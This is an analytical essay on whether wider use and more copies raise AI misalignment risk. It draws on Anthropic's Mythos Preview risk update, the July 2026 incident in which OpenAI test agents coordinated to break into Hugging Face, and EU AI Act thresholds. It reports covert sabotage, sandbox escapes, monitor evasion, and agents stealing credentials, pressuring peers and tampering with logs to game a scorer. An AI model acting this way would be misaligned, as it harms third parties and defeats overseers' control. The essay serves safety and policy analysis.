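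Anthropic does not say how much each effect contributed for Mythos Preview. Its staff used the model more broadly than earlier ones, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction". But at the end of its risk update, Anthropic attributes the higher risk to the model's increased capabilities. The guide comparison therefore supports the view that use matters, but it is weak evidence that use was the main reason for the higher risk.

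Elsewhere in the update, Anthropic gives more weight to how models are used. It considers serious harm very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review everything the models produce. It considers such harm more likely if models routinely carry out major technical projects with very little oversight, as senior employees do.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object to the comparison with a mountain guide. They argue that a climber chooses a guide and a mountain, while people who depend on AI are more like passengers on an aeroplane, with AI as the engine. They are right that most of the people at risk have no say in how Anthropic uses Claude. But the explanation also works with their comparison, because a reliable engine on a full airliner can endanger more people than a poor one on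 a two-seater.

The aeroplane also illustrates correlated failure better than the guide does, because everyone on board depends on the same engine, while a guide's bad decision affects only the group they are leading.

Mythos Preview also may not have been better aligned in every respect. AISI gave an early version research tasks in which small acts of sabotage were already under way. It was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage, and Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that it mostly did so covertly. The set-up was artificial, since the testers had written the first acts of sabotage. When they gave the model ordinary research tasks, it did not start any sabotage.

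### What Claude could reach

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. It had never held such a review before an internal release. Staff used the model for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not always reliably.

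Anthropic's assessment left out the risk from outside use because only a few customers had the model. It focused on the model's use inside Anthropic, where the model had a great deal of access.

Anthropic did not permit the model to manage access controls, the settings that determine who or what can use a system, so the model had no authority to give itself more access. Anthropic also required a second employee to approve any request for access to model weights, and it limited how fast data could leave sensitive parts of its network. For the most autonomous work, it used either sandboxes or automatic filters that block risky actions. But it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these, because the model had already got past earlier versions for harmless purposes.

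The update examines six ways the model could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rates each of its defences as weak or moderate.

| Pathway | What it would take | Defences rated moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Simple acts, repeated very often | Model probably not inclined to do it; staff do not fully trust its work |
| Undermining selected safety research | A few well-chosen acts | Model probably not inclined to do it; monitoring |
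| Hiding backdoors in code for later models to use | Careful strategy, many attempts, or both | Model probably not inclined to do it; monitoring; ordinary security tools |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Enough bad data to change a model without looking suspicious | Model probably not inclined to do it |
| Copying model weights to an outside server and running there | A suspicious first step, then a long and difficult operation | Model not inclined to do it; limited damage even if it succeeded |
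| Running an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic | One successful launch, then staying hidden | Model probably not inclined to use such a copy for harm |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved in the six pathways, and that limits on what it could do were not enough on their own to rule out any pathway. A model that generates training data or runs safety experiments can do that work badly, and Anthropic could remove those opportunities only by giving the work to someone else.

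The number of copies matters most on the first pathway, because a single careless experiment would do little harm and the model would have to do poor work repeatedly to do much. On the last pathway, one instance with the right access might be enough to cause serious harm.

Delegating more work to Claude could weaken the defences even if the model did not change. In April, people or automatic checks still reviewed Claude's work in every critical part of Anthropic's research, mainly to catch honest mistakes. Anthropic therefore thought deliberately poor work was unlikely to lead it to a fundamentally wrong conclusion about a major project, or to make an experiment take more than four times as long to get right. The company expects this defence to weaken as its models become more reliable, because people will have less reason to check them.

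### How much Anthropic delegates

Anthropic has published three figures on how much work it hands to Claude or how many copies are doing that work. All three are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the R&D Automation Index.

| Measure | What it counts | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code | Code accepted into Anthropic's shared codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | How carefully people reviewed the code |
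| R&D Automation Index | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | How close the supervision is |
| Agents running at once | Instances active at the same time on one platform | About 30,000 | What each agent can access |

The code figure measures who wrote the code, not how much work people delegated. In April, people reviewed code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases, and a Claude model also checked proposed changes for errors and security flaws. Claude could therefore write 80 per cent of the code while people still checked all of it.

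If people wrote as much code as before and Claude's code made up 80 per cent of the new total, reviewers would have five times as much code to check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company can accept the delay, hire more reviewers, rely more on AI reviewers, or check less carefully. The last two would increase delegation without changing Claude's share of the code.

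The index is a closer measure of delegation because it concerns who leads the work. It rose at least 26-fold in six months, but Anthropic's models also improved during that time, so the increase does not show how far use can grow while ability stays the same.

The number of agents matters mainly for rare failures. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock and each had a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving in any given hour (an invented rate), they would misbehave about five times a week. The danger would depend on what those agents could access.

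People also seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In a study of its coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong.

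That may be a sensible way to supervise long tasks, but it protects less against actions that do harm as soon as the agent takes them. The study also does not prove that experience caused the change, since people who trusted the tool from the start may have kept using it.

### Whether heavy use reveals misalignment

Using a misaligned model more gives it more chances to do harm, but also gives people more chances to catch it. Anthropic applies this argument to the possibility that a model is *coherently misaligned*, meaning that it pursues the same bad aims in most situations. Such a model would have to hide those aims from staff and monitors every day. Anthropic believes its models up to Opus 4.6 could not have done this reliably, so it finds the lack of warning signs reassuring. It gives this record less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger than usual.

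Anthropic also tested how well Mythos Preview could hide things. In SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. When it wrote out long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. It also could not reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic concluded, with moderate confidence, that the model was not good enough at hiding things to have deceived Anthropic throughout the assessment. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had done badly on purpose, but thought this unlikely.

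The argument is much weaker for *context-dependent misalignment*, which appears only in certain circumstances. If a coherently misaligned model showed signs of it in one session in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one sign in 10,000 sessions would be about 99.995 per cent. But if a rare trigger made the model misaligned in one session in a million, and it showed signs in a tenth of those, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

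Anthropic acknowledges this gap, and one of its experiments illustrates it. Researchers trained a model to start putting bugs in code after people had used it in several sessions that shared a memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem. Its monitoring of deployed models did detect the bad behaviour, but staff were not then using Claude in a way that would have triggered it. A new tool could have led them to do so. A model's past record is therefore less reassuring when a company finds new uses for it, which tends to happen when the company uses the model more.

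The early history of Mythos Preview supports Anthropic's argument in one respect. The most worrying behaviour was discovered through real work inside the company, after the model had passed its 24-hour review. Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe early versions escaping a restricted environment and publicising how they had done it, posting internal code on a public site, and shutting down more computing jobs than a user had asked them to. In response, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised this kind of behaviour.

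But staff learned about these problems because the model had already caused them. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first let staff use it. Discovering problems through use is acceptable only if the damage is small and reversible.

Heavy use also helps uncover problems only if people or monitors notice them. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage of Anthropic's monitoring flagged both incidents, but the system did not alert researchers, probably because later filters prioritised more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic also did not find the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August. The automated monitoring described in the April update did not cover most tests.

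A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring. The monitor caught almost none of the attacks using the best human-designed strategy. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to find that strategy without inside information. This judgement is reasonable for Mythos Preview, but it depends on the model's limited ability, so Anthropic would have to reconsider it for each stronger model.

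In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the risk keeps rising as capabilities improve faster than alignment, and that the lack of a serious accident so far should lower estimates of the risk only modestly. This seems right for rare catastrophes, which would probably not appear in a short record.

Anthropic makes a related argument about harmful plans that would need many copies to carry out. To share such a plan, an instance would have to edit code, send internal messages or get a user to post something, and staff or monitors could read any of these. Even a small chance of discovery per message adds up over many messages. If each of 200 messages had an independent 2 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would be about 98 per cent.

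The calculation does not apply if a single change, such as a harmful instruction in a widely used internal tool, reaches every copy at once.

Instances could also communicate on the open internet, where Anthropic has less oversight. The company considered this risk low, partly because it had not deployed Mythos Preview widely. AISI's agents found one another's messages on GitHub, so this can happen in practice. Anthropic would need a new argument that the risk is low for a model with more users and internet access, even if that model were no more capable than Mythos Preview.

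### Whether capability predicts use

Companies tend to give their best models the most important work. If they always did so, a capability threshold would also be a rough usage threshold, because companies would be about to rely on any model that reached it.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* provides some support for this view. It gives three reasons why risk rises with capability. More capable AI is more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, companies use it more and give it more access and freedom to act, and it is better at causing harm or escaping control. The paper argues that companies have mostly kept AI out of high-stakes work because it was not yet good enough. Once it is, they will probably run it autonomously on a massive scale because that will be very productive.

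The author expects these changes to make risk climb steeply. The post includes guesses about the risk if a company takes no special precautions against hidden misalignment:

| What the AI can do | Risk, as a share of the badness of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Triple the pace of AI research and development | 0.25% |
| Increase it tenfold | About 5% |
| Fully automate it | 25% |

A 5 per cent risk here is one the author considers as bad as a 5 per cent chance of AI taking over the world. The author calls the numbers very uncertain and assumes a typical amount of access for AI at each level, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase comes from use.

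In Redwood's post, the author expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before most of the danger arrives. The post therefore recommends that efforts to trigger burdensome safeguards focus on a later point, when AI is highly capable and at least one AI company already uses it heavily. Capability tests alone can't identify that point, because it also depends on how heavily AI is used.

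At Anthropic, a model's capability predicts how much it is used inside the company better than how much it is used outside. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic uses its most capable models extensively for internal research and engineering. But it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model's hacking skills could also help attackers. It also has no plans to release a later internal model, "Model 2", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Less capable Claude models have far more users.

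Delegation can also grow between one model and the next, for instance if a company loosens its reviews because they are slowing it down.

A developer could allow for this, roughly as Karnofsky's tripwires do, by setting its capability threshold low enough to cover the heaviest use it expects. But it would have to predict how much people will rely on a model, which is harder than counting how much work Claude leads because reliance can grow quickly. The index rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in half a year.

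### Risk ratings after April 2026

Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment in words. In April, it called the risk "very low" but did not say what probability that meant. The harm it was considering was a very large increase in the chance of a later disaster, such as raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half.

| Assessment | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
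| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Unchanged from Mythos Preview |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 Risk Report | Low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

"Low" is the higher of the two main ratings. Anthropic already described heavy use as part of the threat when it assessed Opus 4.6, before the ratings began to rise.

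Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes it as less capable than the leading Opus and Mythos models, but the company still thought it riskier than earlier Sonnets. For Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties and no overall gain in capability over Claude Fable 5, whose risk was also rated "very low". thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was still higher than before Mythos Preview.

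Anthropic made the larger change in its Risk Report of 14 August, which covers the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

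Anthropic said it raised the rating because of the incidents, which showed how its models had behaved when they had access they should not have had. The incidents are better evidence about propensity and access than about the amount of work Anthropic was delegating, so the higher rating does not prove that wider use had made Claude more dangerous. The August report did describe extensive internal use, and said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of Anthropic's merged code. Anthropic also thought that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

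thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but was moderately reassured overall, because Anthropic had revealed mistakes that it was not obliged to publish. This is a real benefit of regular reporting, although outsiders still have to trust that the company has not left out the worst ones.

In September, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 also rated that model as "low". This is higher than the rating for Opus 5, but it may partly reflect what Anthropic had since learned about its models in general, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous. Anthropic published its assessment of Opus 5 on 24 July, six days before it disclosed the cybersecurity incidents.

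## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

Anthropic's view of its own risk depended partly on people noticing if a harmful plan spread among many copies of a model. In July 2026 such a plan spread among hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing, and they worked together to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

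Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the security failures and the training that led up to them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

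### Impossible tasks and a shared service

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block hacking in its released products. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact one another.

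The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

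OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but it had trained the main model involved to be very persistent. The agents rarely gave up, and those with more time to reason were more likely to join the board.

OpenAI gave the sandboxed agents access to Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, so that they could install software. The agents all used the same copy of Artifactory, which does not keep its users' activity separate, so the minimal permissions for installing packages also let an agent see traces of the others and leave messages for them. Someone reviewing those permissions might easily have missed that they allowed the agents to communicate.

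Reaching the internet was harder, because the agents first had to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. As with OpenAI's contest entry, the models' abilities gave them more access.

### The attack by date

The behaviour began in training runs, two months before the attack. The table combines the two accounts, with times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
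|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Several got internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
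| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made Artifactory crash | OpenAI investigated, rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and restarted its tests |
| 8 July | New boards appeared, the main one at about 23:00 | |
| 10 July | One found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them | |
| 11 July | They got data out of a Hugging Face server before dawn and were running commands there by about 16:00 | |
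| 12 July | They spread further, but many stopped running at about 01:30 | |
| 13 July | The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16–17 July | Agents were by now attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down |
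| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and keys for many of its systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. The independent investigation found that, within hours of starting the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would check *how* they had found the answer and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

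OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, although the investigators found only small-scale cases.

### What numbers added

About 1,200 agents found and used the message board, which is no more than 6 per cent of the total if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. A test with ten agents would probably not have produced a message board, and an agent running alone would have had no other agent to write to.

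The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over five days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

The agents divided up the work. Some looked for software flaws, some looked for credentials and others coordinated. A discovery by one agent was soon available to all of them, much as a shared log helped teams in the controlled experiments on puzzle games. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials posted them immediately. The next morning it found a way to get data out of one of the company's servers, and a second agent repeated the technique and shared it. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon another agent ran commands on the servers and became one of the attack's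 main coordinators.

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived that became the most active organiser before the attack. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board but much more computation left, so the first agent passed on its notes. The new agent called itself PHASEONE followed by a suffix that OpenAI has redacted. It wrote that it should delegate the work instead of owning everything, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents they picked at random had received work that traced back to it.

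Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and the organiser played only a minor part. A company that had found and stopped the organiser might therefore have slowed the group without preventing the break-in.

Some agents also ran experiments that could easily make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to everyone else on the board. The organiser appointed "recruiters" to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to volunteer, sometimes by putting them under considerable pressure. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own, more ambitious attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

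These experiments are the clearest case of something one agent could not do. An agent shuts down after it submits its answer, so it never sees what the scorer does next, but an agent in a group can arrange for the others to receive that information. The board also preserved each agent's work, so other agents could continue a project after the agent running it used up its budget.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. They did not test this with a single agent, and they acknowledge that the difficulty of the milestones is hard to judge. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer, which was its main aim, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

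It is less clear whether the break-in itself needed a group. OpenAI's technical report attributes the main chain of steps to an instance of its internal model, whereas the independent account credits at least two agents with the decisive discoveries. In May, agents in training runs had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. One capable agent with enough time might have got in, but it probably would not have spread through so many systems in two days.

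The group was inefficient. Agents overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and accidentally impersonated one another. They developed rules for pausing work and vetoing plans, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. Towards the end, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

### How contact changed behaviour

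In the formula for expected harm, adding copies mainly increases the number of consequential tasks. In this incident, contact between copies also seems to have raised the rate of harmful attempts. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group.

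OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped before running unauthorised code because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused, including one that called the attack clearly unethical and left. A few took destructive action to stop private data from being transferred.

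This is close to the correlated failure described earlier, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same internal model and all of them read the same board. Some agents refused, so the correlation was not complete. The 90 per cent figure is also higher than it would be for average copies, because most agents on the board had gone looking for a way to cheat before they found the board.

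Training had prepared the internal model for this kind of cooperation, and a model without that training might have ignored the board. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to settings where the tool was off. It also found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply over the course of one of the training runs behind the internal model. In some cases, training had rewarded such behaviour.

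### Limits of the investigation

The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined mainly the period from 7 to 13 July. They read the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, many millions of tokens long. They estimate that this material covered just over 90 per cent of what the agents on the board did in that period. They could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the earlier boards from May.

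Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. In one case, an analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they reviewed. One described a malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked a second agent to check the description, it replied that the first agent might have made the act sound *too* concerning.

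GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. The counts of messages and agents on the board come from fairly simple text searches, so they are probably about right. Claims about why agents acted, or how well they coordinated, depend much more on the AI analysis.

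OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worded some passages partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident.

### Whether anyone noticed the plan spreading

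The timeline at OpenAI counts against Anthropic's expectation. The main board started on the evening of 8 July, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI identified them on 20 July, more than 11 days after the board started and a week after the attack ended.

By then Hugging Face had discovered the break-in and shut the agents out. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

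The argument that sending many messages will expose a plan depends on each message having a small, independent chance of alerting someone. For 70,000 messages to have a 50% chance of going unnoticed, each message's chance of alerting someone would have to be about 1 in 100,000. It can be that low, or practically zero, if all the messages are in a place that nobody is watching. The chances are then not independent, and sending more messages hardly raises the risk of discovery.

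An OpenAI team had seen one of the earlier boards in late May, and the staff who handled the alert on 27 June traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board. But the leaders of the response to the July crash did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Anthropic's expectation therefore depends on someone who sees the messages, recognises the danger and has the authority to stop the agents.

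OpenAI had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But OpenAI had improved the monitors to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and they would not have that advantage against a new kind. Agents that wanted to hide from people would presumably also write less openly.

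The incident only partly tests what Anthropic expected, because it happened at a different company and during an evaluation rather than ordinary internal use. The agents had been told to hack, most safeguards were off, and no employee was waiting for their work. Anthropic's argument mostly concerns agents that work alongside staff, who might well notice if their assistants started taking orders from one another. But companies also run very large numbers of agents in tests, and Anthropic's monitoring of tests had a similar gap.

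### Whether the models were below a threshold

OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, so the model had crossed one capability threshold but not the Critical one. OpenAI still listed it as High on 7 August, more than two weeks after disclosing its own part in the attack. The case against relying on capability thresholds would be stronger if the attack had clearly come from models that OpenAI had tested and placed below its thresholds.

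GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. One of them repeated the technique for running commands on Hugging Face's servers, but the internal model led the attack. OpenAI did not give that model's capability level in its August accounts. In July it had called the model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it described the model as highly capable and comparable in scale, but scale refers more to size than to skill.

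On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so the internal model had not received that designation. This does not show that OpenAI had assessed the internal model and found it to be below Critical. In July, the company promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework, but its August reports do not give the model's level.

Some outsiders thought the models might already have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that AI safety experts wanted OpenAI to explain how the threshold worked if this attack did not meet it. Their request was reasonable, because OpenAI's technical report concludes that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which sounds much like the company's definition of Critical.

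However, the definition describes what a *model* can do, and about 700 agents took part in this attack. The message board was in effect a scaffold that the agents had built for themselves, and no tester had planned for it. The model may have been Critical if the group's achievements count towards its level, but if only a lone agent's achievements count, it may have been below Critical even though the group carried out the attack.

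The published facts do not show whether the internal model had reached Critical or only High, which weakens the case considerably. If it had reached Critical, the existing framework covered the danger, because OpenAI's rules for development would have applied, and the failure would be that nobody had applied the threshold in time. If it was only High, the threshold for safeguards during development was set too high to prevent a serious attack by many copies.

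Even the second answer would not show that a weaker model in wide use is more dangerous than a stronger one in narrow use, because no stronger model ran under the same conditions. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also among OpenAI's most capable.

A High rating and the safeguards that come with it did not help much either, because OpenAI had turned off many of its safeguards for the test.

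OpenAI has since treated the attack and Astra's level as separate problems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The rule therefore covers models below Critical, including ones the company never intends to release. It applies based on a model's ability and access to tools, regardless of the number of copies.

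### How alarming the incident was

Cotra, writing for herself rather than for METR, considers the attack far more severe than any earlier misalignment incident on the public record. Six months earlier, a typical case involved a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer it was not supposed to see. She wrote that, compared with those cases, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

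Cotra argues that if agents keep becoming more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive at the same pace, they might try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She expects them to be capable of this within about six months. The group could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company delegated more of its research, the group might gradually gain control of how the company built later systems. Cotra also worries that future groups will hide better, so people may not get another warning as clear as this attack.

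Events after 13 July give her view some support. A later set of agents found the old message board and adopted its system of signatures. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. Work therefore passed from one group of agents to another, and even to another model, without anyone planning it.

Others who studied the attack judged it less harshly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously. Fortune added that the AI did not know it was hacking. That claim is hard to accept given the transcripts published a month later, in which many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope or unethical and took part anyway. But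 Carreira may be right that they had no wish to do damage. They were trying to pass a test, and they lost interest in Hugging Face when they learned nothing there about the scorer.

OpenAI calls the incident both a warning and an outlier. In its view, the attack needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Similar attacks may be much less likely in ordinary use. In an early experiment, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software its customers use.

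The combination of message boards and broken tasks does not look very rare inside OpenAI. Agents there built message boards in May, in June and more than once in July, and agents in AISI's tests did something similar on GitHub. Broken tasks are also common, and OpenAI admits that it cannot ensure every problem in a large training run has a proper solution.

Cotra's forecast is harder to assess, because "halfway to takeover" is an impression rather than a measurement. To maintain a hidden group for months, agents would need a reason to keep it going after their tasks were over, and computing power they could use unnoticed. The July agents had no such computing power and no lasting aim beyond their test, and most of them, including the leaders of the attack, disappeared when their runs ended. However, some had already stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and credentials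 for the group.

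## Reach and tools as legal criteria in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates some models more strictly than others, and its criteria include how many people use a model and what tools it has. The Act may therefore contain a kind of usage threshold, depending on how one reads a few words in Article 51. Because the Act is law, companies could not drop this threshold, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite the ones they set for themselves.

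The Act's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

### Two routes into the category

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, from the EU's official help site for the law, gives two routes by which a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is for models with "high impact capabilities", defined in the Act as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A provider can argue that its model is an exception.

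On the second route, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates a model because it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models on the first route. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes as a group of 60 independent experts.

The presumption does not depend on how much people use a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so processing 50 trillion tokens for customers would take this model about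 10^25 more operations, none of which would count towards the threshold.

To designate a model, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first four are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The other three are closer to the subject of use and access:

- point (e), benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to;
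- point (f), whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach;
- point (g), the number of registered end-users.

Point (e) lists autonomy and tools as part of a model's capabilities, but either "can be decisive" in a designation, according to an FAQ from the AI Act Service Desk. The Act does not define scalability, but the term could cover how easily a provider can run many copies at once.

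Under point (f), the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption settles only one of the seven criteria for systemic risk, and the Commission still has to weigh the others. Point (g) sets no numerical threshold.

### Whether reach alone is enough

The Act's definition of systemic risk is the main obstacle to designating an extremely popular model as a systemic-risk model if it is well behind the best ones. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are by definition the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Reach appears later in the definition, as one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. On this reading, reach can increase the danger from high-impact capabilities, but a model without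 them does not qualify through reach alone.

On the other side, Article 51 refers to capabilities *or* an impact, and the reference to impact would be redundant if only capabilities counted. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading because it would include a model that has either high-impact capabilities or "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the same sentence begins by stating that systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities", which supports the opposite reading. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

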